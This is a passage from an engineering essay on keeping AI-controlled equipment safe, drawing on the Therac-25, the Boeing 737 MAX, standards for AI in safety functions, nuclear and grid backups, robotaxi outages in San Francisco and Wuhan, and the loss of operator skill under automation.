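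On models before the Therac-25, the computer was a convenience added to equipment that could work without it. The Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all of these safeguards. The Therac-25's computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

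The company's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong type of treatment at 4 in a billion and gave no justification for the figure. If the figure was meant per treatment, supporting it with 95 percent confidence would have taken about 750 million error-free treatments.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry and started the treatment. According to Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, the machine's turntable ended up in the wrong position if someone made this change within the eight seconds the machine took to set itself up.

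The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 requested, so the operator pressed a key to continue, as she usually did after a pause. The patient, who died five months later, had already received an overdose, and pressing the key gave him another. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, around 90 to 140 times the 180 that his doctors had prescribed.

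Several other safeguards failed that day. The beam was too intense for the dose detectors, which gave a low reading. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The operator was used to the machine stopping, which had never caused more than inconvenience. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one of the six accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

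The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25 but injured no one, because its hardware interlocks still worked. Create Digital reports that the error triggered a fuse in the interlock.

### Replacing a physical safeguard with a learned one

According to *Medical Devices*, the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Such a record supports a claim of perhaps one dangerous failure in several thousand treatments, which is unacceptable for a machine that can kill. A learned model that replaces an interlock could build up a similar record and give the same false confidence.

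*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that inspectors found no faulty path through the code that controlled the beam's scanning and energy. But they could not vouch for the code with much confidence, because it was complex and their time was limited. The manufacturer therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. A large neural network is even harder to inspect, because it has no readable sequence of steps for each decision.

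In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reviews the field three decades after the accidents and finds that companies still often replace hardware backups with software, or use software to control the backups they keep. She blames misplaced confidence in software. But she argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. A simple device does not fix these, because an interlock enforces whatever limit it is set to, even a wrong one. The dose detectors at Tyler were hardware, but they gave the operator misleading readings because their designers had not allowed for such a strong beam.

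Software takes up less space than a physical safeguard, costs less to copy and can respond to combinations of conditions that no spring or switch can detect. These are better reasons to add a learned safeguard than to remove a physical one. Before removing a physical device, engineers would have to list every danger it prevents, including those the AI itself could cause, and show that the replacement works when the AI fails. They should also investigate every occasion on which the old device acted, because a fuse that seems to blow needlessly may be responding to a fault that would otherwise hurt someone.

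### Choosing a limit: a drone and a drug pump

Engineers rank the ways of reducing risk. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, repeats the order in IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels. Inherently safe design comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. A steam supply too small to overheat the column would be a safer design, a relief valve is a protective device, and a warning label is information.

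Protective devices work best when a single measurable quantity shows that danger is approaching. For example, a small fixed-wing drone stalls, or suddenly loses lift, when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle. If an AI flies the drone, a simple non-AI controller can reject any command that would bring the wing close to that angle. The controller needs no information about the destination or purpose of the flight.

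A limit on the wing's angle to the oncoming air guards against stalls in both straight flight and turns. A fixed minimum speed is less suitable because the speed at which a wing stalls depends on how hard the aircraft is turning. In a level turn, the stall speed rises with the square root of the load on the wing. A drone that stalls at 12 m/s in straight flight will stall at about 17 m/s in a 60-degree bank, where the load doubles. A minimum speed of 13 m/s would not protect it in that turn, while a minimum of 17 m/s would rule out a lot of safe, slow flight.

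Such a limit still needs a reliable sensor. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program containing no AI pushed the nose down whenever a single sensor indicated that the wing's angle was too steep. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The program could act strongly on that one reading, even though an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight.

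Simple devices give less protection in some medical treatments. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. If an AI set the doses, a drug pump with a fixed maximum rate would block a tenfold error, just as a mechanical stop limits a valve. But a dose well inside the normal range can help one patient and harm another, and the harm may take hours to appear and then look much like the disease getting worse. A blood pressure alarm would detect some mistakes, but it would miss damage from too much fluid in a patient whose pressure looked normal.

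No simple device can detect that kind of harm in time, because no single measurement separates a right dose from a wrong one. The hospital has to reduce the risk earlier, for example by letting the AI recommend doses but not set them, or by limiting how much it can change a dose at once. A doctor who reviews each recommendation can provide some protection, but only if they have enough information and time to judge the dose independently.

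### International guidance on AI and safety functions

TR 5469 covers AI that performs a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and AI-controlled equipment that a non-AI function keeps safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 grades AI by its connection with safety. At usage level D, the AI has no part in a safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have isolated it and controlled its behaviour. Existing safety standards then apply whatever the type of AI, and the AI may keep learning during use. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can influence it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act. Engineers then need further evidence about the AI itself, and for the types of AI that are hardest to verify, TR 5469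 gives no known set of methods that would be sufficient.

The AI on the column fits level C better than level D if it can push the pressure towards the limit more often than people did, even though the shutdown system and relief valve are separate from it. Isolating the AI's computer would not change that. Engineers could arguably bring the AI to level D by designing the shutdown system for the highest rate of dangerous events that the AI could cause. Otherwise they have to verify the AI to some extent, which Winther and Fredriksen wanted to avoid by relying on an independent safety function.

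The Bureau of Indian Standards text favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. The backup can be a non-AI controller or a power shutoff. A separate non-AI function can also restrict the AI to a safe range of actions. The text allows a monitor that uses AI, but engineers must justify how independent it is of the AI it monitors.

TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. It notes that established safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. Its successor will be TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, including some for non-AI functions that protect systems using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, reports that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the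 series together. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Drafts at that stage can still change considerably.

### Diverse backups in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has long backed up one protection system with a different one. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey signalled two circuit breakers to open. Opening either one would have shut the reactor down, but both stuck. An operator shut it down by hand within about half a minute, using a second release mechanism in the breakers that the automatic signal did not operate. Both breakers were simple electromechanical devices, and poor maintenance had affected them in the same way. The next year, US regulators began to require additional equipment that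 differed in design from the main shutdown system and would protect reactors if that system failed.

Digital protection systems brought a new version of the problem. If a reactor has four separate channels that all run the same program, one software fault can disable all four. Grosvenor and colleagues cite Liu and Ma's 2026 review of operating experience, which identifies such faults as the main common-cause concern in digital systems and diversity of design as the established defence.

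Since the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has expected designers to consider what would happen if a software fault disabled the whole digital protection system. If the plant could not cope, they must provide another way to perform the lost safety function. This can be an automatic system of a different design or, if there is enough time, an operator with manual controls that bypass the faulty software. In 2023 the commission let designers make more use of risk estimates to justify other measures. Britain's Sizewell B reactor backs up its computer-based protection system with a second one built from magnetic logic circuits, which run no software.

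A learned model would be another source of common-cause failure. Designers would have to assume that four copies of one neural network could all fail together, and keep a backup that works differently. An AI that runs the plant while the existing protection system remains in place raises fewer new problems, as long as it doesn't trigger that system too often.

Regulators are still working out their position. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the commission, in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its AI guidance, expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The assessment also lists ways AI can fail, including unfamiliar conditions, rare inputs and the lack of any way to tell whether an output is correct. In 2026 the commission nonetheless proposed a rule for very small reactors that anticipates autonomous operation. The company overstates the guidance when it claims in its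 abstract that guidance in nuclear power, aviation and national security "now requires" its kind of design. It concedes in the paper that the sources include proposals, concept papers and research, and are "not one certification regime".

### Analogue controls on the power grid

Power companies once protected their lines with electromechanical relays. In a common type, the current in the line turns a metal disc against a spring, and if the current is high enough for long enough, the disc closes a contact that opens the circuit breaker. Modern digital relays do the same job with software and a network connection.

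In a 2007 demonstration at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers sent commands that opened and closed a diesel generator's circuit breaker out of step with the grid, and the resulting forces wrecked the machine. A device that physically prevents the breaker from reclosing until the generator is back in step would prevent this damage, whether the commands came from a hacker or a faulty AI.

In December 2019, Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as part of a defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot programme to protect selected parts of the grid from cyberattack. National laboratories would work with energy companies to find weak points in the companies' control systems, and would study how analogue devices, physical controls and other measures could isolate the most critical equipment.

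The law also called for a national strategy, and in 2022 the Department of Energy published one for cyber-informed engineering. In this approach, engineers first identify the consequences they cannot accept, then change the physical design so that no command can cause them. For example, a water company can keep an AI or an intruder from adding too much of a chemical by installing a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. This is the preferred step in the IEC 61508 ranking because safety no longer depends on a safeguard acting in time.

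The evidence for the approach is mainly engineering arguments and demonstrations like the one in Idaho. These show that physical limits can block particular attacks, but give little idea of how many outages such limits would prevent. Analogue equipment also has drawbacks. A worn mechanical relay may stay broken until a technician tests it or a line fails, whereas a digital relay can test itself continuously and report a fault. Spare parts and people who can calibrate the old relays also become harder to find. Keeping a few simple devices to guard against the worst consequences makes more sense than replacing digital protection everywhere.

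### What simple safeguards cost

Every safeguard that can stop a plant adds some false shutdowns. On the column these mainly reduce production, although shutting down and restarting can be more hazardous than steady running. False stops can also make people less careful, as happened to at least one Therac-25 operator after many harmless malfunctions.

Testing a safety valve can disable it, because a technician may isolate the valve for the test and forget to reconnect it. If this happens once in 200 annual tests and nobody notices until the next test, the valve is disconnected 0.5 percent of the time on average. That is half of the total failure probability assumed for the column's relief valve.

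Staff may also bypass a safeguard to do maintenance or to stop it interrupting production. If they bypass the column's shutdown system 5 percent of the time and it otherwise fails on one demand in 100, it will fail on about 6 percent of demands, making accidents about six times as frequent. Leveson describes reviewing newer control systems that let operators turn off alarms without leaving any sign of it. A bypass is much less dangerous if it is visible to everyone, needs approval and ends automatically. The AI should not be able to activate the bypass.

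Crude limits can also remove the reason for using AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits on a learned controller's output can restrict it until its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself". Suppose the AI on the column saves energy by briefly opening the steam valve to 70 percent when the weather changes. A stop at 60 percent would prevent that even when 70 percent was safe, while a stop at 80 percent would keep the saving but provide less protection. Engineers can often avoid this conflict by limiting the dangerous quantity directly. For instance, a shutdown at high pressure lets the AI use the steam valve freely as long as the pressure stays low.

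Fixed rules do not always reduce performance. When Grosvenor and colleagues removed the rule-checking layer from their system for simulating airflow, the system did 13 points worse on one measure of quality. But this was a company's test of its own system, and it was done in simulations, where a bad action wastes computer time but injures no one. On physical equipment, engineers can compare the AI's output with and without a limit during a trial and decide whether any performance gained by removing the limit justifies losing its protection.

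## Handing over to a person, or stopping, when the AI fails

When no simple device can deal with an AI's failure, the usual plan is for a person to take over or for the system to stop. Both can fail in ways that are easy to leave out of a safety calculation. The fault that disables the AI may also confuse the person taking over, and a machine that stops in the wrong place can endanger the people around it.

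### What a successful handover needs

For a person to replace a failed AI, five things have to be true:

1. Someone notices that the AI has failed.
2. Enough time remains to act.
3. The person understands the situation well enough to choose the right action.
4. The person has the authority to take over, and controls that work.
5. The person isn't already busy with something else.

Suppose the alarm on the distillation column sounds at 8 bar and the shutdown system trips at 9 bar. The operator has ten minutes to act if the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, but only two if the AI has let in so much heat that it rises by 0.5 bar a minute. The operator may spend those two minutes phoning a colleague for permission, as operators at Yokkaichi did. An operator who looks after six columns may not get to this one at all if the same fault upsets all six.

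A handover fails if any of the five conditions is missing. If each condition holds 95 percent of the time when the ones before it have held, the handover succeeds only 77 percent of the time. For the operator to fail only one time in ten, as in the earlier calculation, each condition would have to hold about 98 percent of the time.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have studied handovers in cars in great detail. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation by level. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At level 4, a car that cannot continue its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped or reduced state, by itself.

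Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They examined how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after the car's request to take over or the first sign of danger. The experiments reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from a test with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no need to hurry.

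The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 20 m/s, needs 43 m to stop if a monitor applies the brakes after half a second. Even the typical wait for a driver, 2.72 seconds, increases that distance to about 88 m.

Several conditions changed the average time considerably:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, instead of having free hands | 1.33 seconds longer |
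| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A warning with sound, instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time, instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for warnings each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of practice suggests that the overall average is too optimistic for real driving. Many of the experiments had each participant take over several times in one session, whereas a driver on the road may go months before facing a first failure.

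An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 2 percent of drivers would then take more than 7 seconds. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, anything less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. The real tail may be longer, because the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where a crash hurts no one. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe handover time.

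A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies could explain part of this, since they require both quick reactions and sharp manoeuvres. But the two reviews have conflicting findings on how urgency affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, while the smaller, 51-study review linked urgent requests to times 37 percent longer. The findings also conflict on whether heavier traffic slows drivers down. Given these conflicts, engineers who need a takeover time for a particular car will have to measure it in that car.

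### People who only watch

When an AI asks a person to take over, it alerts them that something is wrong. If the AI doesn't detect its own failure, it makes no request, and the person has to notice the failure unaided.

People are poor at taking over when they have had nothing to do. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, concludes that people who are "out of the loop" have a weaker grasp of the situation and take over less well. It recommends giving the system a safe state to fall back on and testing the person and the AI together. The summary includes no data, but its conclusion fits the driving experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a typical driver took 2.15 seconds to take over from a car that needed no watching and 1.62 seconds from a car the driver was supposed to watch.

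The experiments probably understate the problem, because participants know that researchers are watching them and that something is likely to happen. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver whose only job was to watch and take over if needed, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Automation bias can worsen the problem even when people are watching.

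### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

On the two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed, a false reading from one sensor caused a program to push the nose down. Boeing had counted on the pilots as a safeguard against this. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared the company's assumptions with what three crews did.

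The program tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant flipping two switches to disconnect the motor and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. It therefore classed a false activation as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. The grade determines how strict the safety requirements are, so Boeing's assumption about the pilots also affected how much protection the equipment had to have.

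Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as the program would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single problem tested in the simulator.

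The first crew to face the fault was on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. After several nose-down movements, the captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew made the adjustments by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes, but did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed.

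The US aviation regulator then ordered that the flight manual tell pilots to disconnect the motor and leave it disconnected. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches that disconnect it and appears to have used them. But the stabiliser was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the motor seems to have been working again. The program pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived.

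All three crews noticed that something was wrong, but two either could not work out the right response or could not carry it out in time. Three flights are too few to give a failure rate, but they show why the pilots' reliability in Boeing's tests was a poor guide to their reliability in a real emergency. One faulty sensor created the danger and also set off the alerts that made it hard to understand. Multiplying the chance of a sensor fault by the chance that a pilot fails in a quiet simulator wrongly treats the fault and the pilot's failure as independent.

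The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could cause when they rely on pilots to respond, and that the regulator develop better ways to test assumptions about how pilots will respond. A joint government and industry study had already noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

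Engineers who count on a person to replace an AI can learn from Boeing's omission by including the fault that makes the AI fail when they test the handover. For the column, they could freeze the pressure reading at a normal value in a simulator and see whether the operator notices the problem from other signs. Telling the operator that the AI has failed and timing the response would make the test too easy.

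### The San Francisco blackout

Unlike the pilots, who had to deal with one aircraft, remote staff for driverless taxis help a whole fleet, so they can get more requests at once than they can handle.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, according to its first account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

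In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. It said they had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 pm because the blackout had cut power to some of its own facilities. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and remote staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began to park its cars or return them to their depots.

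The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that, by the regulator's definition, they could not end without outside help. Waymo said that the car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 percent of cases, and that staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest. It added that not all the stops were at dark signals and that the count could include cars held up by congestion or by other drivers. It also argued that nobody could be sure a stopped car had needed help without reviewing each case.

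These are reasonable objections to using 1,593 as a count of blocked intersections. But the 96 percent would also include a car that drove away after 20 minutes, however much traffic it had held up. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to a San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026. The summary refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

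The SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One or more delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also said that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Emergency workers moved at least two of these themselves, which matches the two cases in Waymo's filing.

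Reaching the company was also difficult. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, and one waited 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. According to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), the texts suggest that Waymo did not immediately tell him it had suspended the service. The same blackout overloaded both the people who were the backup for the cars and the hotline that was the backup for those people.

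### How a queue can disable the backup

Waymo has not disclosed how many cars each remote employee supports, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Ten helpers who spend 30 seconds on each request can clear at most 20 a minute. If a blackout causes cars to send 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one in line will wait 15 minutes.

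The figure of 300 assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, a waiting car sends no new requests, so the size of the fleet limits the queue. Suppose each of 800 cars requests help once every 32 minutes while moving. When all of them are moving, they send 25 requests a minute. Once 160 are waiting, the other 640 send only 20 a minute, which is the most the helpers can handle, so the queue stops growing.

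| How often a moving car asks for help | Cars stopped at any time | Time each car is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 hours | About 3 | 30 seconds |
| Every 32 minutes | 160 | 8 minutes |
| Every 16 minutes | 480 | 24 minutes |

On an ordinary day, when each car asks for help every two hours, the helpers are busy only a third of the time. This spare capacity, which a manager might reasonably see as overstaffing, is enough only if the cars need help for separate reasons. The blackout is a common-cause failure because it gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time. The helpers could still manage three times the usual number of requests, but at just under four times, a fifth of the fleet stops.

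A real queue could be worse than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have to free them in a particular order. He also suspects that companies lack good systems for prioritising requests when there are too many. Without one, a car blocking a fire engine waits as long as a car parked harmlessly at the kerb.

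Extra staff would help. In the example, 13 helpers could handle 25 requests a minute. But if the cars asked twice as often, the company would need 25 helpers and would have to pay them to sit idle on most days. Waymo chose to cut the number of requests instead, which is cheaper.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo's filing describes an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark part of a city as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said the company could now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also promised to keep a line of communication with the city open during large events.

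The changes should shorten the queue in another blackout, but they also remove a check. Waymo had added the confirmations because a car might misjudge a dark intersection. If cars now cross without human confirmation, safety depends more on the AI's judgement. The 7,000 successful crossings give some support for relying on it, although it is unclear how many, if any, a human approved.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Waymo, however, argues in its filing that the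 blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. It also opposes a required response time for customer support, saying that staffing needs will change as the cars improve.

Later events support the critics, at least on the need to plan for more than blackouts. In November 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A message that the traffic lights were out would not have prevented these jams.

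### The Wuhan outage

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had a similar failure in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said the failure affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

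Passengers had mixed success getting help. One pressed the car's emergency button, reached customer service within seconds, then got out and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said that the system cut off his emergency calls and that he phoned more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The only official explanation in these accounts is the police's preliminary one, a "system failure". A city transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had fixed. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking 100 days since the outage, attributes the outage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response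 that stopped the cars where they were. This explanation is plausible, but the article gives no source for it. The article also says that several vehicles ran into the back of stopped robotaxis.

If that account is correct, the two outages had different mechanisms. In San Francisco, the cars could still reach the remote staff but had to wait for them. In Wuhan, the cars lost the connection, so more staff would not have helped. Cars that could leave the traffic lane on their own would have reduced the harm in both cities.

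Chinese regulators responded more forcefully than American ones. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April and reopened it to customers in some outer districts only in August. A few weeks after the outage, the government stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits nationwide, which kept companies from enlarging their fleets or expanding to more cities, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car's onboard systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help. California's vehicle regulator said after the blackout that it was working on standards for remote drivers, but the United States still had no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety in May 2026.

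### When stopping is a safe state

Both fleets treated stopping as the cautious choice, and for one car on a quiet street it usually is. Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition is too weak because it sets no minimum standard for where or how a car stops, and he has urged SAE for years to add one. In his view, a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 because it still depends on a person.

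Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops. A car stopped at the kerb is usually in a safe state, but on an elevated expressway at night, other drivers may hit it and its passengers can't safely leave.

The car must also be able to stay there. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. The cars could have moved out of the way at first, but once their batteries died, they had to be towed.

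The number of vehicles that stop at once matters as much. One stopped car delays a few drivers, but a hundred can block the routes that ambulances and recovery trucks need. Ten recovery crews that each take half an hour to remove a car would need five hours to clear a hundred, even on open roads. Engineers therefore have to decide whether stopping is safe both for a single car and for the whole fleet in the worst event that could stop it.

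It is safest to stop the cars before they get into trouble. On 23 November 2026, five days after the reports of cars stuck in floodwater, Waymo paused its entire San Francisco service from 4 am because of approaching storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Parked cars would not block fire engines, but anyone who relied on the service had to find another way to travel during the storm, and the pause had no end date.

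## Keeping people able to do the work

A person can replace a failed AI only if they can still do its job, and they lose most of their practice when the AI does it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they can't work out how to automate. The automated tasks are often the easy, frequent ones that kept operators in practice. Operators therefore lose skill, but when they have to step in, something unusual is probably wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

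An operator at Yokkaichi who worked 200 eight-hour shifts a year would have made or watched about 6,400 valve adjustments in that time, at a rate of one every 15 minutes. With the AI in control, operators make none, and an operator's first adjustment in years may come during a fault.

Watching the AI is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If deposits slowly block the column's heater, the AI can open the steam valve a little more each week, and the operator will see a steady level until the valve is fully open.

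Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She argued from earlier research rather than a new experiment, but researchers have since tested parts of her argument on pilots and doctors.

### Hand control, diagnosis and the current state

Bainbridge separated three things that an operator needs in order to take over.

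- **Hand control.** A skilled operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. An unpractised one overshoots and has to correct, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own mistakes.
- **Diagnosis.** Working out what has gone wrong takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall such knowledge more slowly if they seldom use it, and they can't learn it properly in a classroom, because it develops through acting and seeing the result.
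- **The current state.** Someone running a process by hand knows what it is doing now and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge notes that operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

Training can restore an operator's skill at hand control and diagnosis, but even an expert can learn the current state of the process only by following it. If the column's shutdown system will trip in ten minutes, the operator has less time to do this than those early arrivals allowed themselves.

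Manual control skills and diagnostic skills also fade at different rates. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

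### Sixteen airline pilots

Airline pilots today leave much of the work of flying to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience, in a realistic simulator. The pilots flew parts of a flight with different automation switched off, while a second pilot did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

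The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings for those failures. In one test, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude while the other altimeters in the cockpit worked.

| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, flying by hand | 47 of 48 |
| Staying within 300 feet of the assigned altitude during arrival, flying by hand | 43 of 48 |
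| Setting the final approach course without the navigation computer | 12 of 16 |
| Locating the point at which to abandon the approach, without the computer | 9 of 16 |
| Staying within 300 feet of the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 4 of 16 |

The pilots steered well by hand, although only two said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer. They found navigation harder, and only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error. None had recently practised navigating without the computer.

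All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not check it against the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills better if they follow what the automation is doing. The correlation could also arise because weaker or less conscientious pilots daydream more.

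The main limitation is that the researchers tested each pilot only once. They had no earlier scores and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. Some of the tasks may be hard for any pilot. However, the pattern matches the 1971 experiment, which tested the same people before and after a break.

Switching off only some of the automation caused a separate problem. When pilots steered by hand while a computer displayed commands and controlled the engines, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 climbs after abandoned landings. With no autopilot or displayed commands, they missed it by that much in only 2 of 32. A person who has practised full manual control may therefore still struggle when only part of the automation is working.

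### Colonoscopy before and after AI

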